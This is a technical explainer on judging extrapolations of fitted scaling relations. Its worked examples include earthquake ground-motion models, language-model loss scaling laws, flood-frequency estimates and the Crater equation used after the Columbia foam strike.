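# Reviewing extrapolations of fitted scaling relations to extreme cases

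## What a scaling relation is and when it is extrapolated

A scaling relation is a fitted formula that predicts one quantity from the size of another, such as the shaking at a building site from the magnitude of an earthquake, or the error of a language model from the number of its parameters. Engineers and AI developers fit the formula to cases they have observed, called its calibration data, but they often need to apply it to a larger or rarer case. A dam owner may have eighty years of river records and need to estimate the flood that comes once in ten thousand years. An AI developer can usually afford only one very large training run and has to choose its settings based on many small runs. In both cases, someone extrapolates the formula beyond its calibration data, and someone else has to judge the result before a dam or a budget depends on it.

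The calibration range is the set of input values, and combinations of those values, that the calibration data cover. Extrapolation means using the relation outside that range, or at probabilities too low to observe in the data. Earthquake and flood engineers have been doing this for decades longer than AI developers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Fitting a power law

Many scaling relations are power laws:

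y = a·x^b

The constant a sets the level and the exponent b sets how fast y changes. Multiplying x by some factor always multiplies y by the same amount, wherever x starts. With b = 0.5, quadrupling x doubles y. With b = −0.1, x has to grow about a thousandfold before y halves. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a + b·log x

which is a straight line with slope b on axes marked in logarithms.

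Least squares finds that line by making the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. Write u for log x, v for log y, and ū and v̄ for their averages. Then

b = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / Σ(u − ū)²  and  log a = v̄ − b·ū

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a prediction that is 10% too high counts equally for a small case and a huge one. The formula for b gives most weight to points far from ū, so a few cases at either end of the data can largely determine the exponent.

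### A relation for earthquake shaking

A ground-motion model is a fitted relation that predicts shaking from magnitude, distance and, in most versions, site conditions. Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, teaches with one that Cornell and colleagues published in 1979. It is obsolete, and Baker chose it because a reader can work it by hand:

ln PGA = −0.152 + 0.859·M − 1.803·ln(R + 25) + 0.57·ε

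PGA is peak ground acceleration in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. M is the earthquake's magnitude, R is its distance in kilometres, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the last term, which represents scatter, ε is a random draw from a standard bell curve and 0.57 is the standard deviation of ln PGA around the fitted value. PGA falls as a power of (R + 25). Magnitude is a logarithm of the earthquake's size, so the magnitude term is also a power law in size, and one more unit of magnitude multiplies PGA by about 2.4.

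For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away, the equation without its scatter term gives ln PGA = −0.979, or 0.376 g. This is the median, so half of such earthquakes shake the site harder. The mean is about 18% higher because scatter that is symmetric in ln PGA is skewed towards high values in g. One standard deviation of upward scatter multiplies the PGA by 1.77.

Newer ground motion models are far more complex than early ones. Douglas and Edwards (2016), in *Recent and future developments in earthquake ground motion estimation*, compare a 1964 model that has three coefficients and was fitted to 46 records to a 2014 model that has roughly 40 coefficients and was fitted to over 15,000 records. Even so, the scatter around the models' predictions has hardly shrunk since the 1970s.

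### Residual variability and epistemic uncertainty

In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded values from 0.15 g to more than 1 g for a measure of shaking related to PGA. This scatter of single observations around the fitted curve is residual variability, which engineers call aleatory variability. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which curve or parameters are right, and more knowledge could reduce it.

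Suppose an engineer has twelve independent recordings, all from magnitude 6.5 earthquakes at 10 km, with a standard deviation of 0.57 in ln PGA. The average of the twelve ln PGA values estimates the log of the median with a standard error of 0.57/√12, or 0.16. With 1,200 recordings, the standard error would drop to 0.016, and the engineer would know the median almost exactly. The next recording would still typically differ from the median by as much as before, because the standard deviation would still be 0.57. A prediction interval, a range meant to contain a new observation with a stated probability, has to include both the error in the estimated median and the scatter of individual recordings around it.

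The standard error understates epistemic uncertainty because it assumes that the form of the equation is right. Twelve recordings at magnitude 6.5 provide no evidence about whether the 25 in ln(R + 25) suits a magnitude 8 earthquake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) starts from the observation that the geological data often permit several interpretations, over which experts disagree.

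The boundary between the two also depends on the model. Baker attributes much of the scatter to crude inputs, which reduce a complicated rupture to one number and everything the waves pass through to another. A better model could in principle predict part of the scatter, so Douglas and Edwards prefer to speak of apparent aleatory variability with respect to a chosen model.

### A relation for training loss

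Language models have a scaling relation of their own, the neural scaling law. The version most in use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a finite time on a finite sample. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

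When D is fixed, E and the data term together form a floor, and only the loss above that floor follows a power law in N. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the straight line on logarithmic axes as the middle part of the curve, between an initial plateau and the floor.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants from more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They compared the logarithms of predicted and observed loss using the Huber loss, a variant of least squares that gives outliers less influence. Their purpose was to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text, which the fitted formula gives because training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations.

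As written, the formula has no scatter term corresponding to the 0.57 in the earthquake model. Its epistemic uncertainty is easier to see, because Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split by three methods from overlapping sets of runs. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method. The exponents are close, but at the compute budget of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model of the time, the fitted formula recommended 40 billion parameters, while the team settled on 70 billion.

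### From a relation to a hazard curve

A ground-motion model describes the shaking if an earthquake happens, but a designer also needs to know how often a given level of shaking will occur. The annual exceedance probability of a level is the chance that shaking exceeds it in any one year, and a hazard curve plots that probability against the level. Flood engineers draw the same kind of graph for water. In *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019), guidance from the Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency that runs dams, the level is the height of a reservoir or river.

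To build a seismic hazard curve, an analyst lists the possible earthquakes and, for each, multiplies how often it happens by the probability that it exceeds the level in question. The products then add up:

annual rate of exceeding x = Σ (yearly rate of event) × P(shaking > x, given the event)

The relation and its scatter supply the probability on the right. In Baker's example, Fault A produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes, 10 km from the site, at a rate of 0.01 a year. The median shaking is 0.376 g, so half of these earthquakes exceed that level, at a rate of 0.005 a year. The fitted value of the log of shaking is −0.979, with a standard deviation of 0.57, so 1 g (ln 1 = 0) lies 0.979/0.57 = 1.72 standard deviations above it. About 4.3% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point, so shaking exceeds 1 g at a rate of 0.00043 a year. Fault B produces only magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, 20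 km from the site, at a rate of 0.002 a year and with a median of 0.564 g.

| Level of shaking | Fault A, per year | Fault B, per year | Total, per year | Share from Fault B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.376 g | 0.0050 | 0.0015 | 0.0065 | 23% |
| 1 g | 0.00043 | 0.00032 | 0.00075 | 42% |

Repeating the sum for many levels gives the whole curve. Without the scatter term, neither fault would ever produce 1 g, so every exceedance in the bottom row comes from the upper tail of the residual variability. Fault B ruptures only a fifth as often as Fault A, but its share of the exceedances grows as the level rises, and beyond about 1.5 g it contributes more than Fault A.

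When these rates are small, they are practically equal to annual probabilities. If earthquakes occur independently of one another, as is usually assumed, the probability of at least one exceedance in t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t). For the two faults together, a building that stands for fifty years has about a 28% chance of experiencing shaking above 0.376 g and just under a 4% chance of experiencing shaking above 1 g.

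In real studies, the event rates come from another scaling relation, the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. The far end of a hazard curve can therefore depend on two extrapolations. Analysts handle epistemic uncertainty outside the sum by computing a separate hazard curve for each candidate model, weighting the curves by their confidence in each model, and reporting the average or the spread.

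### Three kinds of extrapolation

Extrapolation to larger inputs is the most familiar kind. Hoffmann and colleagues used it to design Chinchilla, the model they trained to test the scaling law. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, while the largest model in the fit had 16 billion. The gap in compute was wider. The largest budget in one of their three methods was 3 × 10²¹ operations, and Chinchilla used about 190 times as much, matching Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on a wide range of tasks. This result supports training smaller models on more text. It is weaker evidence that 70 billion parameters is the best size, since nobody trained a 40-billion-parameter model on the same budget.

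Extrapolation to rarer outcomes can happen even when the inputs are ordinary. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the record at a dam site is often 50 to 100 years long, while risk studies for high-hazard dams need a curve that extends past an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000. A century of records has about a 1% chance of containing even one flood that rare. Hydrologists therefore extend a distribution fitted to smaller floods, such as an extreme-value distribution, and the Bureau warns that curves taken "substantially beyond the data cannot be verified." The same kind of extrapolation is easy to overlook in earthquake models. The bell curve has no upper end, so the equation for Fault A also gives a rate for 3 g, a little over one in a million a year, with the same apparent precision as its rate for 0.376 g.

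Applying a scaling relation to a different kind of system is an extrapolation even when the numbers stay within the fitted range. Diffusion language models, for example, produce text by refining a whole passage over several passes, whereas ordinary language models write one token after another. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) refits the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to diffusion models and reports exponents similar to those of ordinary models. But at a given budget, the best diffusion model needs 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than the Chinchilla allocation, and is correspondingly smaller. A developer who used the old constants would have increased model size at about the right rate but made the model too large. Some transfers do work. Douglas and Edwards cite a finding that shaking from earthquakes induced by human activity is statistically similar to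 shaking from shallow natural ones. In both cases, researchers had to measure the new system to learn whether the old relation applied.

### What the reviewer decides

A reviewer has to decide whether the result is reliable enough for the decision that depends on it, and a good fit doesn't establish that. In the Fault A example, suppose that a safety rule accepts shaking above 1 g at a site at most once in 2,000 years, a rate of 0.0005 per year. The site passes with a rate of 0.00043. If the median shaking were 20% higher, the rate would nearly double to 0.0008 and the site would fail. A 20% increase is 0.18 in ln PGA, and twelve recordings fix the median only to within a standard error of 0.16. Both medians are compatible with the data, so measures of fit can't determine whether the site meets the rule.

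AI developers have already acted on a flawed scaling relation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to language-model training and concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues put both factors at about 3.2. The gap widens for a hundredfold increase, where the first result calls for 30 times the parameters and the second for 10 times. Many developers had followed the earlier advice and trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to losses that Kaplan and colleagues took from early in training, before the runs had converged. The power laws fitted those losses well enough, but the losses were a poor guide to how finished models would perform.

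The replacement formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, deserves the same scrutiny. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, argues that a loss formula should be tested on runs with more compute than those in the fit. On that test, the Hoffmann formula did worse as the gap in compute widened. It may still be accurate enough for splitting a compute budget, where a moderate error in N raises the loss only slightly, but not for forecasting the loss itself.

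An extrapolation therefore needs to be more accurate when the decision is close. If the rule for Fault A had allowed 1 g once in 500 years, the site would have passed with either median, and twelve recordings would have been enough. In its guidance, the Bureau of Reclamation advises teams to consider how sensitive a dam's safety decision is to the flood estimate before moving to a more detailed level of study.

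## What the calibration data cover

A fitted formula gives an answer for any input, including inputs far outside its calibration range. Engineers relied on such an answer, from a scaling relation called Crater, to estimate damage to the space shuttle Columbia while it was in orbit on its last flight, STS-107, in January 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air came in through the breach the foam had made and melted the wing's structure from inside. The shuttle broke up and its crew of seven died.

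### The Crater equation

Engineers derived the original equation in 1966, during the Apollo programme, to estimate the pits that micrometeoroids leave in a spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the tiles on the underside of the shuttle, which shield its aluminium airframe from the heat of re-entry. Its usual job was to check on launch day whether ice falling off the fuel tank could threaten the tiles. The equation is a product of power laws:

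p = 0.0195 · d · (V − V\*)^(2/3) · (L/d)^0.45 · ρP^0.27 · ST^(−1/4) · ρT^(−1/6)

Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρP are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. V is the part of its velocity perpendicular to the surface, and V\* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. ST and ρT are the tile's compressive strength and density, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant. If a projectile triples in every dimension, the predicted depth triples.

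The calibration data came from ice drop tests in 1978 and from tests with pieces of sprayed-on foam in 1979 and 1999. The largest projectile had a volume of 3 cubic inches, and each test targeted a single tile, while the shuttle carries tiles in groups. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed that larger pieces could hit the shuttle. The Board compared the tests with the strike:

| Quantity | Tests or validated range | STS-107 analysis | Inside? |
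|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Diameter, d | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Length over diameter, L/d | 1–20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Projectile density | 1–3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 lb per cubic foot | Yes |
| Velocity | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second | Yes |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | In part |

Volume is not an input to the equation. Someone who checked only the inputs would have found L/d, density and velocity in range and the diameter too large by a factor of three, which might have seemed a modest extrapolation, but the volume was too large by a factor of 400. The analysts also had to represent a block of foam as a cylinder. They chose one 6 inches across and 20 inches long, which has a volume of about 565 cubic inches, less than half the Board's figure for the foam.

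Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because they regarded Crater as conservative, since it had predicted deeper holes in the calibration tests than the projectiles made. They also noted that the equation ignores the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest.

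The dense layer was a physical reason to expect less damage, although no test had measured how well it resisted a block of this size. The argument from past over-prediction was weaker. Crater had over-predicted depth for projectiles of 3 cubic inches or less, and the engineers assumed that it would also do so at 1,200 cubic inches. They extrapolated both the equation and its past error, but trusted only the second extrapolation. According to the Board, Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown, so neither the alarming depth it predicted nor the engineers' reassuring correction had support.

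The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. More general impact codes existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them, because matching their results to test data took time.

### The leading edge of the wing

The foam hit the leading edge near panel 8, not the tiles on the underside, so the accident never tested Crater's prediction for tiles. Panel 8 is one of a row of panels made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. The team had a separate relation for these panels, similar to Crater, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing ice at the material. The ice projectile was 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. Ice seemed the only realistic threat at the time, and the work was meant to help designers choose how thick to make the panels.

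This relation indicated that a foam strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. A separate study of the debris's possible paths identified 15 strike regions and their angles, and only one path led to the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Together, the two results implied that the foam would have made a hole in the wing if it had followed that path. The team reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded that a foam strike at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. The Board calls this a qualitative extrapolation because the team used judgement to decide how far the lower density raised the critical angle.

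The foam and ice cases differed in angle and mass as well as density. At the same speed, a strike at 21 degrees has a perpendicular velocity about 38% higher than one at 15 degrees. A piece of foam that large weighs about 1.7 pounds, more than twenty times as much as the ice projectile, even though foam is less dense. Some engineers were uncomfortable extrapolating from ice to foam, but nobody analyzed the panels again, and mission managers never heard the full list of assumptions. The Board concluded, in findings that Spaceflight Now reprinted, that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge and that Crater was inadequate for evaluating debris damage.

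The team tried to get data on the actual case. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, asked for outside help to photograph the wing in orbit. He wrote that without better images, the answers might vary widely, "ranging from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Managers cancelled the requests for images.

### Comparing every input with the data

The basic check is a table like the one above, made before anyone looks at the prediction, that lists the calibration range of each input beside its value in the new case. The table should also include quantities that the formula omits but that might matter physically, such as the volume of the projectile or the arrangement of the tiles, and any differences in the system itself. For example, the same shuttle flew with bolt catchers, which hold the severed bolts when the booster rockets separate. Their certification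 was based on analysis of similar but not identical catchers, and the Board found that nobody had tested the flight hardware.

How far a fitted relation can safely be extrapolated depends on what else changes with the input. American flood engineers have a map of skew, which measures how lopsided the distribution of a river's yearly floods is. The map is based on river basins smaller than 3,000 square miles. The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) advises against using it for basins more than two or three times that size, because the landscape features that control skew differ in large basins. This limit is a judgement about rivers, and a factor of three could be harmless or ruinous elsewhere, but the example is useful because it includes a reason that a reviewer can examine.

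Checking each input separately can miss cases that lie outside the test data, as Crater's limits show. A foam cylinder 2 inches across, at the upper end of the validated diameters, and 40 inches long satisfies the limits on diameter and L/d. But its volume is about 126 cubic inches, 42 times that of the largest test projectile. Even the shortest permitted cylinder of that diameter, 2 inches long, has a volume of more than 6 cubic inches, about twice that of the largest test projectile.

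### Combinations of inputs: convex hull and leverage

Suppose a ground-motion model is fitted to seven records: magnitude 5 earthquakes at 10 and 20 km, magnitude 6 at 20, 40 and 80 km, and magnitude 7 at 80 and 160 km. Real collections tend to have similar gaps, because large earthquakes are rare and seldom happen close to an instrument, and distant small ones are too weak to record well. A designer wants to predict the shaking from a magnitude 7 earthquake at 10 km. The magnitude and the distance are each within the range of the records (5–7 and 10–160 km), but no record is close to that combination.

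The convex hull makes this exact. It is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points, and with two inputs it is the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around them. A new point x lies inside if it is a weighted average of the data points:

x = Σ wᵢxᵢ,  with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

A weighted average of the records can have magnitude 7 only if all the weight is on the two magnitude 7 records. Those records are at 80 and 160 km, so their weighted average distance cannot be 10 km, and the designer's case is outside the hull. With more inputs, a computer can use linear programming to find such weights or prove that none exist.

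Leverage measures how far a new case lies from the data in the directions that matter to the fit. If X is a table with one row of inputs per record (including a constant 1 for the intercept) and x is the row for the new case, then

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

When the records scatter independently and equally around the curve, h times the variance of that scatter is the squared standard error of the fitted value. A high h means that the data fix the curve poorly at that point. For records in the fit, h averages the number of coefficients divided by the number of records, here 3/7. A common check is to compare the new case with the highest leverage in the calibration data. With magnitude and the logarithm of distance as inputs, the seven records give:

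| Case | Each input in range? | Inside the hull? | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6 at 40 km | Yes | Yes | 0.14 |
| Magnitude 7 at 160 km (highest in the data) | Yes | Yes | 0.48 |
| Magnitude 7 at 10 km | Yes | No | 4.48 |
| Magnitude 8 at 320 km | No | No | 1.14 |

The case that passes both range checks has by far the highest leverage. Magnitude 8 at 320 km fails both, but it follows the trend of magnitude and distance in the records, so the fitted line is less uncertain there than in the first case. This comparison assumes that the formula still holds at those values. Leverage depends on the input values and the chosen equation, so it would be the same even if magnitude 8 earthquakes behaved quite differently from smaller ones.

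Neither test detects a gap in the middle of the data. If all the records came from magnitude 5 and magnitude 7 earthquakes, magnitude 6 would lie inside the hull and have low leverage, despite having no observations. A plot of the inputs, or the distance from the new case to the nearest few records, would reveal the gap. The hull test also becomes much harder to pass as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs that can each be high or low have 1,024 combinations, and few data sets have records near all of them.

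The small runs used to fit neural scaling laws do not combine the largest models with the most training text, because compute limits the product of the two. Suppose a developer caps each small run at 3 × 10²¹ operations, and training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6·N·D operations. A model with 1 billion parameters can then train on 500 billion tokens, but one with 16 billion can train on only about 31 billion. A run with 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens would have both inputs within the range of the small runs but need 16 times the compute of the largest one. On logarithmic axes, it must lie outside the convex hull of the small runs, because the logarithm of compute is the sum of the logarithms of N and D plus a constant, and no weighted average of the small runs can exceed their maximum. The same is true of any run that uses more compute than every run in the fit,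 however that compute is divided between parameters and tokens.

### How many observations the data are worth

A thousand records can carry much less information than their number suggests. Some ruptures produce unusually strong shaking for their magnitude, and then all the instruments around them read high together. The effective sample size is the number of independent records that would fix an average equally well. For groups of equal size,

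n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of records, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between two records from the same group. If six earthquakes supply 100 records each and ρ is 0.25, the 600 records are worth about 23. More instruments would hardly help, since six earthquakes can never be worth more than 6/0.25, or 24. With a standard deviation of 0.57 in ln PGA, as in the 1979 relation, the standard error of the average is 0.12. An analyst who treated the records as independent would report 0.02.

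The loss is worse for the magnitude coefficient than for the distance coefficient, because all the records of one earthquake share its magnitude. Six earthquakes supply at most six magnitudes for estimating the effect of size, but each supplies up to a hundred distances. A reviewer should therefore count earthquakes when assessing an extrapolation to larger magnitudes, while the number of records is more informative for an extrapolation in distance.

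River gauges have the same problem, because one storm can raise every river in a region. Twenty gauges with fifty years of data each provide 1,000 station-years. If the yearly peaks at any two gauges have a correlation of 0.3, those station-years give about as much information about an average as 150 independent years would. For rare floods, the figure could be lower if the largest storms cover more of the region than ordinary storms do, or higher if they cover less. For this reason, *Hydrologic Hazard Curve Estimating Procedures* (Swain, England and colleagues, 2004), a report for the Bureau of Reclamation, judges regional data by the number of stations, the length of their records and how independent they are.

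For AI systems, the groups are often families of similar tasks. If 200 tasks come from ten families of twenty variants, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 19 independent tasks. The same question about independence applies to the tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to estimate time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate.

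### Selection and censoring

Some records are missing because the shaking was too weak to trigger the instrument. Suppose that at some distance the trigger level equals the true median shaking. Half of the earthquakes then leave no record, and the other half average 0.8 standard deviations above the median. With a standard deviation of 0.57, the typical recorded shaking is about 58% higher than the true median. The bias grows with distance because fewer earthquakes reach the trigger level, so the fitted curve falls off too slowly. Similarly, if a developer drops unstable training runs before fitting a scaling law, the fit describes only runs that succeed.

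Adding floods from before the gauge existed introduces selection bias into a flood record. A gauge station records the highest flow of every year, however small, but earlier floods appear in newspapers and town chronicles because they were big. The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group calls such historical peaks a biased sample and permits their use only when the analyst can name a threshold and a period in which every flood above it was recorded. The threshold should be a level at which almost everyone would have noticed a flood, perhaps the height of an important building.

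Suppose a gauge has run for 50 years and recorded one flood above the threshold, and town records show two more in the preceding century. That is three large floods in 150 years, or one every 50. Adding the two historical floods to the gauge data as two extra years would give three in 52, or one every 17. Bulletin 17B, the federal guideline that the Work Group was explaining (Bulletin 17C has since replaced it), corrects for this with weights. Each of the three large floods counts once. Each of the 49 ordinary years on the gauge counts (150 − 3)/49 = 3 times, so it also represents two unmeasured years. If the analyst can't establish the threshold and the period, they leave the historical floods out of the calculation.

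The unmeasured years in this example are censored, meaning that the analyst knows only that their floods stayed below a limit. Censoring can also leave only a lower limit, as when a scar on a tree shows that the water reached at least that height, or it can leave a range. Censoring does much less harm than unrecorded selection because a limit is still information. Bulletin 17B's weights have no effect if no flood passed the threshold, but Swain and colleagues consider it valuable to know that a river has never reached Main Street.

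A newer method, the Expected Moments Algorithm, can use all of these observations. It first fits a distribution to the mean, spread and skew of the measured floods. It then uses that distribution to work out what the censored floods would contribute on average, recalculates the mean, spread and skew for the whole period, and fits again. It repeats this cycle until the results stop changing.

### Paleofloods as a longer record

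Rivers leave traces of floods that no one recorded. Silt lines on canyon walls, boulder bars and damaged trees mark how high the water came, and undisturbed ground can show where it hasn't been. Hydrologists in the western United States can often use such paleoflood data to build records 10 to 100 times longer than conventional ones.

A longer record helps only if the river behaved in the past as it does in the case of interest. Reinders and Muñoz (2021), in *Improvements to Flood Frequency Analysis on Alluvial Rivers Using Paleoflood Data*, studied the Mississippi at Vicksburg, where a gauge record covers 1887 to 2015. After a disastrous flood in 1927, the federal government greatly expanded the levees and other works along the lower river. Reinders and Muñoz used only floods from before that expansion, which left 41 of the 128 years, so their estimates describe the older, unregulated river.

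Sediment from three oxbow lakes, which are bends that the river has cut off, extends the record. Bigger floods carry coarser grains into such lakes. Researchers had fitted a relation between grain size and flow for floods that the gauge measured, then used it to estimate the flows of 45 floods over about 500 years. Each of these paleoflood estimates therefore comes from a fitted relation with its own calibration range. Flow estimates made this way typically have errors of 10% to 30%.

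Reinders and Muñoz measured the effect of such errors by simulation. They drew artificial flood records from a known distribution, estimated the 100-year flood from each and compared the estimate with the true value. Adding six error-free paleofloods reduced the typical error of the estimate by 75% with a 20-year gauge record and by 45% with a 100-year record. The benefit disappeared when the paleofloods had random errors of about 20%. With 80 years of gauge data, adding two such floods made the estimate worse than using the gauge alone, and adding eight doubled its error.

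For Vicksburg they therefore used only the three largest paleofloods, whose flows had errors of about 10%. The confidence interval for the 100-year flood became 54% narrower and the one for the 500-year flood 62% narrower, while the estimates fell by 9% and 12%. The narrower intervals depend on the assumption that the lakes recorded every flood larger than the smallest of the three. The analysis also assumes that floods are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. The three floods date from about 1609, 1620 and 1625, which might be chance or might mean that the climate of those decades was unusual.

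Results at other sites are mixed. The US Geological Survey's *Flood-Frequency Estimation for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities* (2020) compared flood-frequency curves with and without older data on several rivers. On the Red River at Winnipeg, paleofloods appeared necessary for reasonable estimates of very rare floods. At Rapid Creek and Spring Creek in South Dakota, they helped to put one exceptional modern flood in context, but the uncertainty about very rare floods stayed extraordinarily large. On the Escalante River in Utah, where the paleofloods were much bigger than any flood in the gauge record, including them may have increased the uncertainty. This is not a reason to leave them out, since the gauge record gave a narrower interval partly because it happened to contain no floods of that size.

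### The Bureau of Reclamation's limits

The Bureau of Reclamation has turned considerations like these into a table of how far each type of data can credibly support a flood estimate. Swain and colleagues give a typical limit, for the data available at most sites, and an optimal one, for the best data they could foresee in the western United States. Both are annual exceedance probabilities:

| Data | Typical limit | Optimal limit |
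|---|---|---|
| Streamflow at the site | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Regional streamflow | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Streamflow and paleofloods at the site | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Regional precipitation | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Regional streamflow and regional paleofloods | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Combinations of regional data sets | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

For a single gauge, the limit of extrapolation depends on the length of the record. Hydrologists generally advise against extrapolating beyond twice that length. Gauge records in the western states rarely exceed 100 years, so the limit there is usually at most the 200-year flood, which has a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in any year. For a more usual 50-year record, the limit is the 100-year flood. A 50-year record has about a 39% chance of containing at least one flood that large, so the estimate stays fairly close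 to what someone might have observed.

The optimal limit for paleofloods at a single site is 1 in 10,000, even if traces of older floods survive, because only floods from the last 10,000 years or so occurred in a climate similar enough to today's to be relevant. Regional precipitation has the same limit because rain gauges in mountainous country seldom provide enough clearly independent data to go further.

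These numbers are the judgement of specialists at a workshop that the Bureau sponsored in 1999, and Swain and colleagues present them as a guide to be adjusted for each site. They don't follow a single formula. The limit for a gauge is twice the length of the record, but a paleoflood record of about 4,000 years, combined with regional streamflow, supports a typical limit of 1 in 15,000, almost four times its length. Other specialists set the limit differently. The worked examples in Bulletin 17B go to 1 in 500, although the records in question usually cover 20 to 60 years. The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group inferred a consensus that this was acceptable if necessary, though "not necessarily accurate or reliable". Both sets of guidance tie the limit to the data instead of to the smoothness of the fitted curve.

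Dam safety studies need estimates beyond even the best of these limits, sometimes for floods with a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring in a given year. Floods that rare "border on the unknowable", as Swain and colleagues put it, and the Bureau caps its curves at the largest flood that hydrologists consider physically reasonable for the site. The Work Group advises extrapolating only as far as the decision requires and looking for independent evidence, such as records from comparable rivers nearby. Longer extrapolations need more of this evidence. If the estimate remains very uncertain and an error would be catastrophic, the group suggests considering a design that would fail less disastrously if the flood were larger than expected.

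## How uncertainty grows beyond the data

An engineer who stays within limits like the Bureau of Reclamation's still needs to know how far off an estimate could be. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the standard prediction interval is

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

For a power law, x and y are the logarithms of the two quantities. The new case has input x₀, and ŷ is the height of the fitted line there. The n observations have average input x̄, and Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)² measures the spread of their inputs. The residual standard deviation s is √(SSE/(n − 2)), where SSE is the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the observations and the line. The multiplier t sets the interval's probability and accounts for s being an estimate. For a 95% interval, t is 2.31 with ten observations and close to 1.96 with hundreds.

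The 1 under the square root accounts for the residual variability of the new observation, and the 1/n accounts for the error in the height of the line at the average input. The last term comes from the error in the slope. The line pivots about the average point, so a small error in slope becomes a large error in height far from that point. The last two terms sum to the leverage h of the new case.

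Suppose ten observations have inputs from 1 to 100, evenly spaced in log₁₀ from 0 to 2, and s is 0.2. Then x̄ is 1 and Sxx is 4.07. The slope term is zero at the centre of the data (an input of 10) and 0.25 at the edge, but it reaches 2.2 at an input of 10⁴ and 6.1 at 10⁶. The 95% interval extends by a factor of about 3 either way at the centre, 7 at 10⁴ and 17 at 10⁶. Scatter accounts for 91% of the interval's squared width at the centre, while the slope term accounts for 85% at 10⁶.

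Analysts sometimes report the uncertainty of the line alone, which leaves out the 1, the term for scatter around the line. In this example, they would report a factor of 1.4 instead of 3 at the centre, and 14 instead of 17 at 10⁶. The mistake matters most close to the data. Further out, widening the range of inputs can reduce uncertainty more than adding observations within the existing range. Doubling the range of log x reduces the error in the slope about as much as quadrupling the number of observations.

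### What the interval leaves out

The formula assumes that one straight line holds all the way to x₀. Suppose instead that a different mechanism takes over just beyond the last observation and changes the slope by 0.3. An input of 10⁴ is two powers of ten past the last observation, so the true log₁₀ y shifts by 0.6 and y changes by a factor of 4. At 10⁶, y changes by a factor of 16. The ten observations are the same with or without the change in slope, so the formula gives the same interval.

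| Input | Straight line, 10 observations | Straight line, 100 observations | Line with curvature, 10 observations | Shift if the slope changes by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | none |
| 10⁴ | 6.9 | 2.8 | 4,800 | 4.0 |
| 10⁶ | 17 | 3.3 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 16 |

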